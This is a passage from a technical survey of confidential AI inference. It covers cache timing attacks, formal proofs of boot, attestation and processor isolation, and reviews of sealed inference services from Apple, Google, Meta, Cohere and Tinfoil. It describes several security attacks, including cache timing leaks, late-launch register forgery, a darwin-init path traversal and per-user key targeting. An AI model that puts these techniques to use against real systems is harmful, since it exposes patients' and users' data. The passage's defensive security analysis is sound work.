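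Adding the customer's identity to the label would stop this, but customers could no longer share cached work. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that such defences increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. Their system keeps the shared cache and counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive text. Once the count passes a limit, the system delays answers so that they look uncached. In tests on three models, this left the attacks little better than random guessing.

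Mirage doesn't hide the timing of the first few guesses, and its bound on the attacker's later advantage depends on how closely the delayed answers imitate uncached ones. Such a term is measured, and longer keys don't shrink it. If ε_leak were 0.01, for example, it would be about 10²² times 2⁻⁸⁰. For patient data, a separate cache is safer. The hospital can get much the same effect itself by starting every prompt with a secret random string, because a cache match has to begin at the first token.

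The new bound would still depend on non-interference, which is much harder to support for a model server. An inference engine, its GPU drivers and its scheduler contain far more code than AEGIS's relay, and schedulers routinely let one request affect the timing of another.

The weights would also need a separate game. Customers see the model's answers, which depend on the weights, so the leakage profile in this game has to include every answer. Such a proof could show that nobody can copy the weights from memory or disk, but it couldn't rule out a customer training an imitation model on the answers.

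## Formal proofs of boot, attestation and isolation

The AEGIS proof assumes that the hardware isolates memory and signs only truthful reports. Other researchers have tried to prove parts of these assumptions, with work ranging from the first code that runs at boot to the rules a processor uses to keep virtual machines apart. Each proof is about a simplified model, so its value to the hospital depends on what the model includes.

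### What a quote proves about boot

Datta, Franklin and colleagues (2009), in *A Logic of Secure Systems and its Application to Trusted Computing*, developed LS², a logic for working out what a TPM quote implies about the software that started on a machine. They wrote the boot process as a few short programs. The adversary can run any other programs alongside them, which may read memory, write to memory that nobody has locked, extend registers, change network messages and restart the machine. These programs can't break cryptography or write a chosen value into a register. A typical statement in the logic has the form

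[P]_I^(t₁, t₂] A

which means that A is true whenever thread I runs exactly the program P between times t₁ and t₂, whatever other programs do in the meantime.

The boot proof works backwards from the register's final value. One axiom is that if a register holds the result of n measurements, it must earlier have held the result of the first n − 1, with no reset since. Another is that a register can hold its starting value only because the machine was reset. In the toy boot example, the register ended at 85, so it must have held 66 before that, 37 before that, and 00 at the start, which means the machine was reset.

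This history shows what the machine measured, but not that anything ran. To show that a program ran, the proof assumes that only the boot process can extend the register while the machine starts. If the register contains the boot loader's measurement followed by the kernel's, the boot loader must have run, because nothing else could have added the kernel's measurement. In the same way, a measurement after the kernel's shows that the kernel ran. Nothing follows the last measurement, so there is no evidence that the last program started, and the machine might have restarted just after measuring it.

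This matters to the hospital because the inference server usually comes last. The AI company could fill the gap by having the server extend one more value once it is running. The table shows what the hospital can conclude from a quote that passes every check.

| Claim | Does it follow from the quote? |
|---|---|
| The register held the approved value at some point | Yes, if the TPM's key is secret |
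| The approved boot loader and kernel ran after the last reset before the quote | Yes, if only the boot process could extend the register |
| The inference server started | No, if its measurement is the last |
| The measured programs were unaltered in memory | No, the proof assumes this |
| The same software is running now | No |

The boot protocol in the model has no nonce, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the evidence is recent. Even with a nonce, the operator could restart the machine with different software immediately after the TPM signed the evidence.

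A failed proof also exposed an attack. Some processors offer **late launch**, which starts a small program in a protected environment without restarting the machine. When Datta and colleagues added late launch to their model, they could no longer prove the boot theorem, because an attacker could trigger a late launch during boot, before the boot loader had measured the kernel. The launched program could then add the approved measurements to the register without running the approved software, and the TPM would sign the expected value. The researchers restored the theorem by assuming that a late-launched program can't access the boot register while the machine is starting.

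Used by itself, late launch gives the verifier stronger evidence than ordinary boot. The hardware locks a separate set of registers for the launched program, which extends them with an end marker when it finishes. The verifier therefore learns that the program did its work after the verifier chose its nonce and ran to completion. The proof doesn't depend on the firmware, boot loader or operating system. The researchers took less than an hour to compare the proof's conditions by hand with Flicker, a real security kernel of about 250 lines, but they acknowledge that this did not formally verify the code.

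*Cerisier* (2026) presents a newer program logic for attestation. Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, has verified all the paper's theorems and case studies, so mistakes in the proofs are unlikely. However, the logic describes a capability machine, a type of processor whose pointers carry permissions that software can't forge, and AMD's and Intel's server chips work differently.

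### The order of measurements

Boot is a single chain of measurements, but a running server may contain several programs that measure each other. Coker and colleagues (2011) set out five principles for such systems: evidence should be fresh and comprehensive, its meaning should be explicit, the machine should control what it discloses to whom, and the verifier should get evidence about the attestation mechanism itself. Rowe (2016) noted in *Principles of Layered Attestation* that these principles did not cover the order of measurements, and showed that the order can determine whether an attacker escapes detection.

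Suppose the AI company's server scans itself for malware before the hospital sends any notes. One component checks the scanner and another checks the kernel, which could hide files from the scanner. If the scan comes first, an attacker who broke the scanner weeks ago can let it report a clean system and then repair it just before it is checked. If both checks come first, the attacker must either break the scanner or the kernel in the short time between its check and the scan, or have already broken one of the components that check them.

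Rowe proved this as the "recent or deep" theorem. Suppose that a system measures everything from the bottom up, that no measurement reports a problem, and that the target t is nevertheless corrupt when a component measures it in event e. Then at least one of these is true:

- ms(o′, o) ≺ cor(o) ≺ e for some o in D¹(t)
- cor(o) ≺ e for some o in D²(t)

Here ≺ means "happened before", ms(o′, o) is the measurement of o by o′, and cor(o) is the corruption of o. D¹(t) contains the components that measure t and whatever they need to run properly, in this case the scanner and the kernel. D²(t), the layer below, contains the two checking components.

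The proof starts from the missed malware, which means the scanner or the kernel was corrupt during the scan. If that component was clean when the system checked it, the attacker corrupted it afterwards, which is a recent attack. If it was already corrupt, the check should have revealed this, so something deeper must have been corrupt too. The hospital can limit recent attacks by rejecting late answers. If the deadline is ten seconds, the attacker has at most ten seconds to corrupt the scanner or kernel.

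The theorem assumes that an uncorrupted component always measures correctly. Rowe acknowledges that real measurements can miss a corruption because they cover only some of a program's data. The theorem therefore describes the best that any order of measurements can achieve.

The hospital also needs evidence that the measurements happened in the right order. If all the components extend the same TPM register, a corrupted scanner can add plausible values for checks that never took place. Rowe proposes giving each component a register that only it can extend. TPM chips can distinguish only five groups of components, so a virtual TPM with more registers would suit this design better.

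Verifiers can specify the order of measurements in Copland, a language for layered attestation. A Copland phrase states what to measure, where and in what sequence, and one component can pass a request to another, according to *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020). *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) turns these phrases into graphs of how evidence moves between components, which helps an analyst find where an adversary could alter it. Copland relies on separate code to interpret each layer's evidence, according to *TrustMee* (2026), which proposes sending that code alongside the evidence and running it in a sandbox. An error in the code could make the verifier accept bad evidence even if the measurements were taken in the right order.

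### Searching a protocol for attacks

Other proofs cover the messages that machines exchange. They usually assume a **symbolic attacker**, also called a Dolev-Yao attacker, who can read, block, alter, replay and invent any message on the network but can't break cryptography. The proofs represent an encrypted note as an indivisible symbol, Enc(note, k), and the attacker can learn the note only by obtaining the key k.

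The programs Tamarin and ProVerif search for a sequence of steps by which such an attacker could violate a stated property. They can cover any number of simultaneous sessions. If the search ends without finding an attack, no attack exists in the model, but some searches never end. Researchers used ProVerif to analyse the attested TLS protocols described earlier.

Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Serverless Computing*, used Tamarin to check the attestation protocol of Hacher, a system that runs short programs, called functions, inside a confidential virtual machine. A small trusted monitor runs at the machine's highest privilege level and isolates each function from the guest operating system. If the AI company provided a function that summarises notes, the protocol would work as follows:

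1. The AI company gives the hospital the function's public key.
2. The company sends the monitor a nonce. The monitor returns a report signed by AMD's security processor, which contains the nonce, the monitor's measurement and the hash of a new public key.
3. After checking the report, the company sends the monitor the function's private key and a list of approved measurements.
4. The hospital encrypts its note, together with a fresh key for the answer, to the function's public key.
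5. The monitor decrypts the note, runs the function and returns the encrypted summary. An attached report covers the monitor, the function, the input and the output.

To save time, the monitor reuses its earlier measurements and measures only the input and output of each new request.

The researchers proved two main properties, which they call lemmas. Without its time labels, the secrecy lemma is

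Secret(s) ⇒ ¬K(s) ∨ ∃A (Compr(A) ∧ KnowSecret(A, s))

where K(s) means that the attacker knows s, Compr(A) that the attacker has compromised party A, and KnowSecret(A, s) that A has access to s. In other words, a secret stays secret unless the attacker compromises someone who has access to it. The authenticity lemma states that if the user accepts a result, the expected monitor really computed it from the expected function and input.

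The authenticity lemma would also be true if a mistake in the model prevented users from ever accepting a result. The researchers therefore checked that a user accepts a result in at least one run of the protocol.

The secrecy proof worked only when the function provider was listed among the parties with access to the user's input. The provider holds the function's private key, so an AI company acting as the provider could decrypt a hospital's notes if it intercepted them. This is consistent with Hacher's threat model, which assumes that users trust the provider. A hospital that wants to hide its notes from the AI company would need a different design, such as one in which the private key never leaves the monitor.

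Tamarin also showed that the protocol lacks **forward secrecy**, which protects old messages if someone steals a long-term key later. An attacker could record the hospital's traffic in January, steal the function's private key in June and read all the January notes. Sabanic and colleagues treat this attack as out of scope. Replacing the key regularly and erasing the old one would limit the damage.

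The proof treats the hardware as a black box. The model represents a report as gen(m, d, u), for machine m, software measurement d and user data u, and its central equation is

verif(gen(m, d, u), m, d) = true

so a genuine report always passes the check. The model also assumes that the security processor never leaks its secrets or signs a false measurement, and that the hospital receives the right public key. The proof is good evidence that Hacher's messages fit together under these assumptions.

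### A machine-checked proof about forgery

Symbolic tools assume that nobody can forge a signature. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (Zain, Mähn and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect attestation to the security of the signatures it uses. SSProve is a library for Rocq that supports game-based proofs like the one for AEGIS.

They compare two versions of a signature service. In the real version, the verification function does the usual calculation with the public key. In the ideal version, it looks up the message and signature in a list of everything the service has signed. A forged signature isn't on the list, so an attacker who can forge one can tell the versions apart. The attestation service adds one step. It hashes the machine's state together with a challenge and signs the hash. The most useful result is a reduction:

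Adv_attestation ≤ Adv_signature

An attacker therefore gains nothing by attacking the attestation service instead of the signature scheme it uses.

Zain and colleagues also report that no attacker has any advantage against their complete protocols, so both sides of a similar inequality are zero. This is weak evidence against forgery because, in the signature protocol, the service signs a message and then checks that same signature, so the attacker never submits a forgery. The proof requires only that genuine signatures pass the check, which would be true even of a scheme that accepted every signature.

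The researchers could not complete the proof for the separate signing and checking functions, where an attacker can submit anything. SSProve would have required

VerSig(pk, s, m) = ((m, s) ∈ S)

for every public key pk, signature s, message m and list S. This can't be true in general, because nothing in the statement says that S contains the signatures made with the matching private key. They leave open whether the framework or the textbook definitions should change. The reduction is still valid, but the hospital has to get its confidence in the signature scheme from elsewhere.

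The reduction for these separate functions also assumes that the hash function never gives two inputs the same result, which is impossible for any function that shortens its input. The model also assumes that the machine's state never changes. That is reasonable for a check of the boot process, but it excludes an attacker who takes over the inference server later. The researchers also report a gap in the development, because SSProve couldn't connect random key generation to the condition that genuine signatures pass verification.

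### Checking the rules of processor isolation

In *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) checked the rules AMD's processors use to isolate confidential virtual machines. Das works for AMD, and Weerasena and Mishra work for the University of Florida. The three wrote a model of about 1,360 lines from public specifications and reference code, using Rosette, a language that turns questions about a program into logical constraints. A solver then looks for values that break a rule.

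The model has tables for the virtual machines, their encryption keys, the owners of memory pages and the stages of a machine's life. It represents AMD's commands as changes to these tables. The adversary is a hypervisor that can start, pause and stop virtual machines. The researchers checked 23 properties in about 37 seconds:

| Type | Number | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 14 | One machine's key can't decrypt another machine's memory | All passed |
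| Integrity | 7 | A machine can't skip a stage of its launch | All passed |
| Availability | 2 | The hypervisor can always regain control, and a waiting machine eventually runs | The first passed, the second failed |

The failure was expected, because AMD makes no promise that the hypervisor will run a virtual machine.

It is harder to judge how much the 21 successful confidentiality and integrity checks establish. In the published code for page ownership, the program assigns a page to machine 42 and uses the solver to check whether any other machine owns it. The solver finds none, but the hypervisor takes no hostile action between the assignment and the check. This example shows that the model's table stores one owner for each page, but it doesn't show that an attacker can't change the entry. Weerasena and colleagues give only an informal argument that the model and properties together cover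 every security-relevant step.

The model also assumes that a trusted cloud company has set up the platform correctly, although the cloud company is the party the hospital wants to guard against. It leaves out the processor's internal workings, including the caches and the routing of memory traffic. Fabricked, Staleus, Mior and Skyfall, the software attacks described earlier, all exploited such details. The successful checks are evidence that the published rules are consistent, which is useful to AMD's designers. The hospital can't use them to determine whether a chip follows those rules, so the checks don't contradict the attacks.

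Weerasena and colleagues list similar work on Intel's SGX and TDX, Arm's TrustZone and a security monitor for confidential virtual machines. They contrast formal proofs with Google's review of TDX, in which reviewers examined the components with code-analysis tools. The reviewers identified 81 possible ways to attack TDX and confirmed ten security flaws, and their work led to five changes. The review could not rule out other flaws, but it examined an implementation, which the proofs above mostly don't.

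### From the model to the machine

A correct proof can fail to protect the hospital if the machine breaks one of its assumptions. This has already happened to each kind of proof:

| Proof | Assumption | How real machines broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot logic | Registers return to their starting value only when the machine resets | Werling and colleagues reset separate TPM chips while the computer kept running |
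| Hacher's protocol | AMD's security processor signs only true measurements | Battering RAM and Fabricked produced false reports |
| Reduction in SSProve | The attested state doesn't change | Attackers can exploit flaws in software after boot |
| AMD isolation model | The platform starts correctly, and memory works as specified | Mior left part of the ownership table uninitialised |

**Unverified code** can break a guarantee without any hardware attack. Hacher cuts the trusted software from about 4.8 million lines in an ordinary confidential virtual machine to 1.1 million. The Tamarin proof assumes that this software follows the protocol, but doesn't check the code. Zain and colleagues plan to narrow this gap for Rust programs by using a tool called hax to translate the code itself into the proof system.

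Configuration can make a proof irrelevant. For example, the host can read the memory of a virtual machine in debug mode without breaking any of AMD's rules. A protocol proof likewise assumes that the verifier performs every check. Cocos AI's client accepted evidence with an empty field, so a proof about the intended protocol would not have covered the program that customers ran.

The hospital can combine the separate proofs into one guarantee only if each proof establishes what the next one assumes, against the same attacker. Hacher's proof assumes that the security processor's reports are true, but the AMD model covers launch stages and page ownership and doesn't prove that every signed report is true. The attacker in Hacher's model is on the network and can compromise particular parties, while the attacker in the AMD model is a hostile hypervisor. Neither model includes an attacker who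 places a circuit board between the processor and its memory.

Mechanisms that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, as late launch and measured boot were. In *Compositional System Security in the Presence of Interface-Confined Adversaries* (2010), Garg, Franklin and colleagues, the team behind LS², proposed a remedy in which each component has a fixed interface, larger trusted components combine calls to these interfaces in known ways, and the adversary can use only the same interfaces. In another paper, Garg, Franklin and colleagues wrote that a systematic understanding of secure composition "has not emerged yet". The 2010 method suits software that an attacker can reach only through defined commands. It is less suited to physical attacks, because an attacker who drops writes before they reach memory isn't using any interface the designers listed.

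## How deployed services combine the parts

The proofs describe abstract models of machines, so the hospital also needs to know what real services do. Apple, Google and Meta run sealed AI services for features in their own products. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Tinfoil, a smaller provider, offer sealed inference to outside customers.

The table compares these services with the working list of properties. D means the provider documents the property, E means outsiders have examined at least part of it, and P means the provider has only promised it or was still phasing it in. An empty cell does not mean the service lacks the property.

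| Service | No administrator access | Protected storage | Policy-enforced access | Attested code | No retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own chips | D: no remote shell | D: keeps no user data | D: devices accept only logged software | E: researchers can run the real image | E: only approved log fields may leave |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | P: rule also covers the host | P: keeps no user data | P: two roots of trust | P: Apple will publish all programs | P: same rule as on Apple's chips |
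| Google Private AI Compute | D: no shell | P: encrypted memory for each user | E: keys go only to attested servers | E: public record of programs | E: controls on outgoing data |
| Meta Private Processing | D: confidential virtual machines | | D: app sets minimum firmware | E: auditors found gaps | |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | D: keys stay in the virtual machines | | D: signed policies | D: reproducible builds | |
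| Tinfoil | D: host can't read memory | D: customer holds the key to optional storage | D: router accepts only logged releases | D: reproducible builds | D: only usage records leave |

### Private Cloud Compute on Apple's chips

Apple's original service runs on Apple chips in Apple data centres. Besides the stateless design described earlier, it relies on a public transparency log. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a security researcher's account of an attack on the service, the user's device checks the server's software against this log before sending anything. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address from Apple's servers.

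Apple lets outsiders test its server software by running a genuine server image in a virtual machine. A researcher used this environment to find a flaw in `darwin-init`, the first program that runs on a server. `darwin-init` downloads bundles that contain the operating system and services, then unpacks them with full privileges. For one type of bundle, it joined each file name to the destination folder without checking the name, so a name containing `../` ("go up one folder") could put a file outside that folder.

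An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could use this to plant files during start-up. The researcher did so and redirected the server's telemetry, including its records about inference, to an outside machine. Two checks could have prevented the attack, but the function that should have validated the configuration was empty, and the hash of each bundle was optional.

Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists release 5E290.3 as the fix and describes the attacker as someone with a privileged position on the network. Checking the software against the log would not have revealed the flaw, because the vulnerable program was part of the software Apple had approved. This is good evidence that publishing the software helps, since an outsider found a flaw Apple had missed.

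Apple also commissions audits of the system that prepares and verifies its servers. By July 2026, it had published four reports, each covering twelve months. The auditor examined whether Apple's controls worked but gave no opinion on the AI services. MITRE lists every release before the fix as affected, so the vulnerable code was probably in use during the audited periods. Auditing procedures is therefore a poor substitute for having people try to break the software.

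*OpenPcc*, a paper presenting an open prototype, objects that Apple both operates the service and controls its root of trust. Outsiders can inspect Apple's published programs but can't rebuild all of them from source.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced a second version on Google Cloud, for tasks such as complex reasoning and using tools. It combines TDX-enabled Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still approves all the software but does not run the machines. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also developed open-source host software so that outsiders can inspect what runs beneath the virtual machines.

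Four additions address different failures. The first is an append-only **hardware ledger** of every Google machine in the service, meant to counter supply-chain attacks, in which someone substitutes or alters equipment before it enters service. The ledger should also help against an attacker who extracts the attestation key from a server bought elsewhere, because that server isn't listed. It might not reveal a circuit board that a technician later adds to a listed machine.

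The rule that critical components need attestation from two independent vendors guards against forged evidence. A forged Intel report, like the one DDRop produced, is not enough if the evidence must also trace back to Google's Titan chip. The second attestation doesn't help if both are accurate and an attacker then reads the machine's memory. However, the DDRop attack also requires control of the host, which Apple's attested host software should make harder to obtain.

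**Short-lived inference processes** limit the damage from a malicious request. An attacker might use such a request to exploit a flaw in the shared inference software and read other users' prompts. Restarting the software removes the attacker, who then has to break in again. Apple also uses a separate process to do the initial parsing of each request's network data, so a flaw in the parsing code doesn't immediately expose the rest of the software.

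Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who compromises the inference software can read the prompts it is processing, but can't copy the private key and impersonate the service from another machine. This addresses relay attacks on attested connections, which depend on a stolen key.

It is less clear how much of this had shipped by late 2026. NVIDIA said at the launch that its GPUs "are now used" in the service. Apple said it would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview. It also promised to publish every program, give researchers access to live machines and update its security guide later in the year. These statements establish that the service entered a preview, but not that all its protections were in place when the preview ended.

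The physical attacks described earlier broke TDX, so InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* overstates the protection when it describes the result as cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data at any point. The article also quotes an enterprise architect who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. Google can't hand over prompts it can't read, so the answer depends on whether an authority could compel a physical attack. Apple and Google have not disclosed which regions the service uses.

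### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's own service runs its Gemini models on TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the path of a request:

1. A separate server checks the user's device and gives it an anonymous token, so the user's identity doesn't travel with the request.
2. A relay that another company operates hides the device's network address.
3. The device opens an encrypted connection to a front-end server in an AMD confidential virtual machine.
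4. The front-end server opens further encrypted connections to the model servers. The servers on each connection check each other first.

The user's device checks only the front-end server and relies on that server to check the others. Google calls this "transitive trust". The model servers run on what Google describes as a hardened TPU platform, with protection comparable to a TEE's. Nobody can open a shell on them, and rules restrict what data may leave through logs, monitoring and crash dumps.

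In the 2025 version, Google also judged most of the evidence itself. Its systems compared each server with internal reference values and gave a secret key to those that passed. The device then accepted any server that could prove it had the key. This resembles the passport model with the operator as verifier, so a dishonest Google could have given the key to a different program. Google published hashes of its server programs but only promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

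NCC Group, an outside firm, reviewed the design's architecture and then examined selected components more closely (*Public Report*, 2025). It found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google considered the risk low because the system's many users create a lot of noise.

Google's argument is plausible for a single request on a busy system. It is weaker if an attacker can watch the same person repeatedly, because random noise averages out. With 100 independent observations, the noise in the average is a tenth of the noise in a single observation.

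NCC Group (2025) considered its audit's coverage reasonable overall but noted limits for several components, including the attestation and encryption between the front-end and model servers. The user's device can't check these protections directly, so this is where users most need outside evidence, but the audit's evidence here is limited.

Google has since made the service easier to check. Help Net Security reports that in September 2026 the company published an updated technical brief, along with the software record and independent audit mentioned earlier. The audit is probably the review of Private AI Compute that Trail of Bits lists for the same month.

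### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's service uses confidential virtual machines on AMD processors to handle WhatsApp messages for AI features. Two security firms have reviewed parts of the service. NCC Group's *Reports* lists a 2025 review of the message summarisation feature, and Trail of Bits found the missing nonce and incomplete measurements discussed earlier.

Trail of Bits also found a weakness in how Meta hid users' identities. Meta uses **Oblivious HTTP**, a protocol in which a relay can see who sent a request but can't read it, while the service can read the request but can't see who sent it. The user's phone obtains the service's public key before sending anything.

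A malicious server could identify a user despite the relay by giving that user a key that nobody else has. Suppose a doctor's phone receives key 1 and every other phone receives key 2. The server can then link any request encrypted to key 1 to the doctor, even though the relay hid the phone's address, and could send it to a compromised machine.

The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that Meta had left out a defence that the protocol's standard requires against this attack. Apple defends against it by publishing its keys in the transparency log, where a special key for one person would be visible. Meta's flaw alone doesn't reveal any messages, since the virtual machine still protects them, but it undermines non-targetability.

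Meta has since added the nonce, but the relay attacks on attested TLS described earlier may still affect its service. In late 2025, *private ai clouds are the future of inference* noted that Meta, like Apple, lacked fully reproducible builds.

### OpenPcc, an open prototype

The hospital can't send its own workload to Apple's, Google's or Meta's service. The designers of OpenPcc, published in June 2026, wanted others to be able to build an equivalent with hardware anyone can buy. The prototype uses Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100, and it has three parts:

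- An **inference node** runs the model in a confidential virtual machine. It creates a key pair at start-up and keeps the private key inside.
- A **gateway** forwards encrypted requests and stores recent attestation results. It can't decrypt anything.
- A **client** checks the attestation result, confirms that it covers the node's public key, and encrypts the prompt to that key.

Intel's attestation service checks both the processor and the GPU, then signs a single token covering both. This design places the root of trust with the chip makers instead of the company that runs the service. The node erases each prompt and its KV cache before it returns the answer.

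*OpenPcc* reports tests with Llama-3 8B at 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. The median delay before the first token rose by 6.73%, and the median generation speed fell by 3.78%. The largest increase in delay was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt. Each attestation took about two seconds, but the result remains valid for five minutes. If the node answers 200 requests in that time, attestation adds an average of about 12 milliseconds per request.

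The comparison understates the percentage slowdown from protection because the unprotected baseline used the same slow gateway. With 64 simultaneous requests and 1,024-token prompts, the model alone generated 63 tokens a second for each user, but only 26 through the gateway. If protection added 1.5 milliseconds to each token, that would be about 4% of the 38 milliseconds a token takes through the gateway, but 9% of the 16 milliseconds it takes without it. A company with a faster gateway should therefore expect a larger percentage slowdown. The tests also exclude real network delay because the client ran on the same physical computer as the node.

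A hospital that adopted OpenPcc would need to change at least one setting, because the client accepts processors whose status is "OutOfDate". That status can mean that the firmware lacks security fixes, so a machine with a publicly known flaw could pass attestation. The design also leaves side channels out of its threat model, and the prototype has not been used in a public service.

The same paper grades other services on seven properties, but its grades are best read with caution. Its table gives Google full marks for separating the operator from the root of trust, while its text criticises Google for combining the two.

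### Two services that the hospital could buy

With **Cohere**'s Model Vault Encrypted, the hospital runs a small program from Cohere that checks the processor and GPU before it encrypts any prompts. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the check follows the background-check model on AMD processors, and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU measurements. On Intel processors, it follows the passport model, and Intel's attestation service issues tokens valid for a few minutes.

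Cohere says the software inside the virtual machine is open source and anyone can rebuild it. Cohere publishes the approved measurements in signed releases and records the signatures in a public transparency log. The hospital's program installs a release only if the signature is valid. Cohere could still approve a harmful version, though not in secret, so a cautious hospital would have an auditor read each release before installing it.

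**Tinfoil** checks the model's weights as well as the code, so customers can confirm which model is answering. It stores the weights on a read-only disk with a dm-verity hash tree, whose root hash appears in a public configuration file. The kernel's start-up options include the hash of that file, so the processor's report covers it. The virtual machine also checks its GPU while starting and stops if the check fails.

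The hospital's software verifies a router, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine. The router then verifies the machine that runs the model. The router's measured code lists the public software repository each model must come from, so Tinfoil's ordinary servers can't substitute another. However, the router accepts the latest signed release from that repository, so a new model program can enter service without changing the measurement that the hospital checks. To notice the change, the hospital would have to read the router's published list of accepted releases.

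Tinfoil says that its optional storage volumes resist tampering, but that an operator can restore an older copy. It also says that the router sends its billing system usage records containing token counts, the time, the model and the customer's API key, but no prompts or answers. Tinfoil can therefore see which customer sent each request and when. Its description of the client's check mentions no fresh nonce, and the client may receive a stored copy of the attestation report through a proxy. If the check does lack a fresh nonce, Tinfoil may share the replay weakness that Trail of Bits found in Meta's service.

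Both accounts come from the companies' own documentation, which describes much that an auditor could check but is not evidence that an auditor has checked it.

### What the main model providers offer

Most businesses use models through a provider's ordinary programming interface (API). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in September 2026. None of the four let customers verify through its API that inference ran in a TEE. Amazon and Google sold confidential computing as infrastructure but did not connect it to these model services. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference.

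Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology, and expects providers could close it within two or three years. The services above already run models with attestation, which supports that view. OpenAI's confidential product and Google's confidential TPU were not yet generally available in November.

Customers of the ordinary interfaces have to rely on contracts, retention settings and audits instead. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers zero retention as an option. Google's standard period is 90 days, with a separate 60-day period for certain advanced models. Anthropic publishes security certifications, including SOC 2 Type II, for which an auditor examines a company's controls over a period. Amazon gives customers access controls and audit logs.

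These measures can reduce the risk considerably, but they don't let the hospital check which program reads its notes while the model is working. Zero retention covers only what happens to the notes after the model answers. A certificate shows that an auditor was satisfied with past controls, but it doesn't show that a particular machine is safe today.

The hospital could also build its own sealed service around a model with public weights. Google Cloud provides software for both ends of the connection that checks the confidential virtual machine, then encrypts prompts and answers between the hospital and the inference server. The hospital would no longer need to trust a model provider with its notes, but it would have to maintain the reference values, review updates and decide which firmware is safe. It also couldn't use models that companies offer only through their own interfaces.
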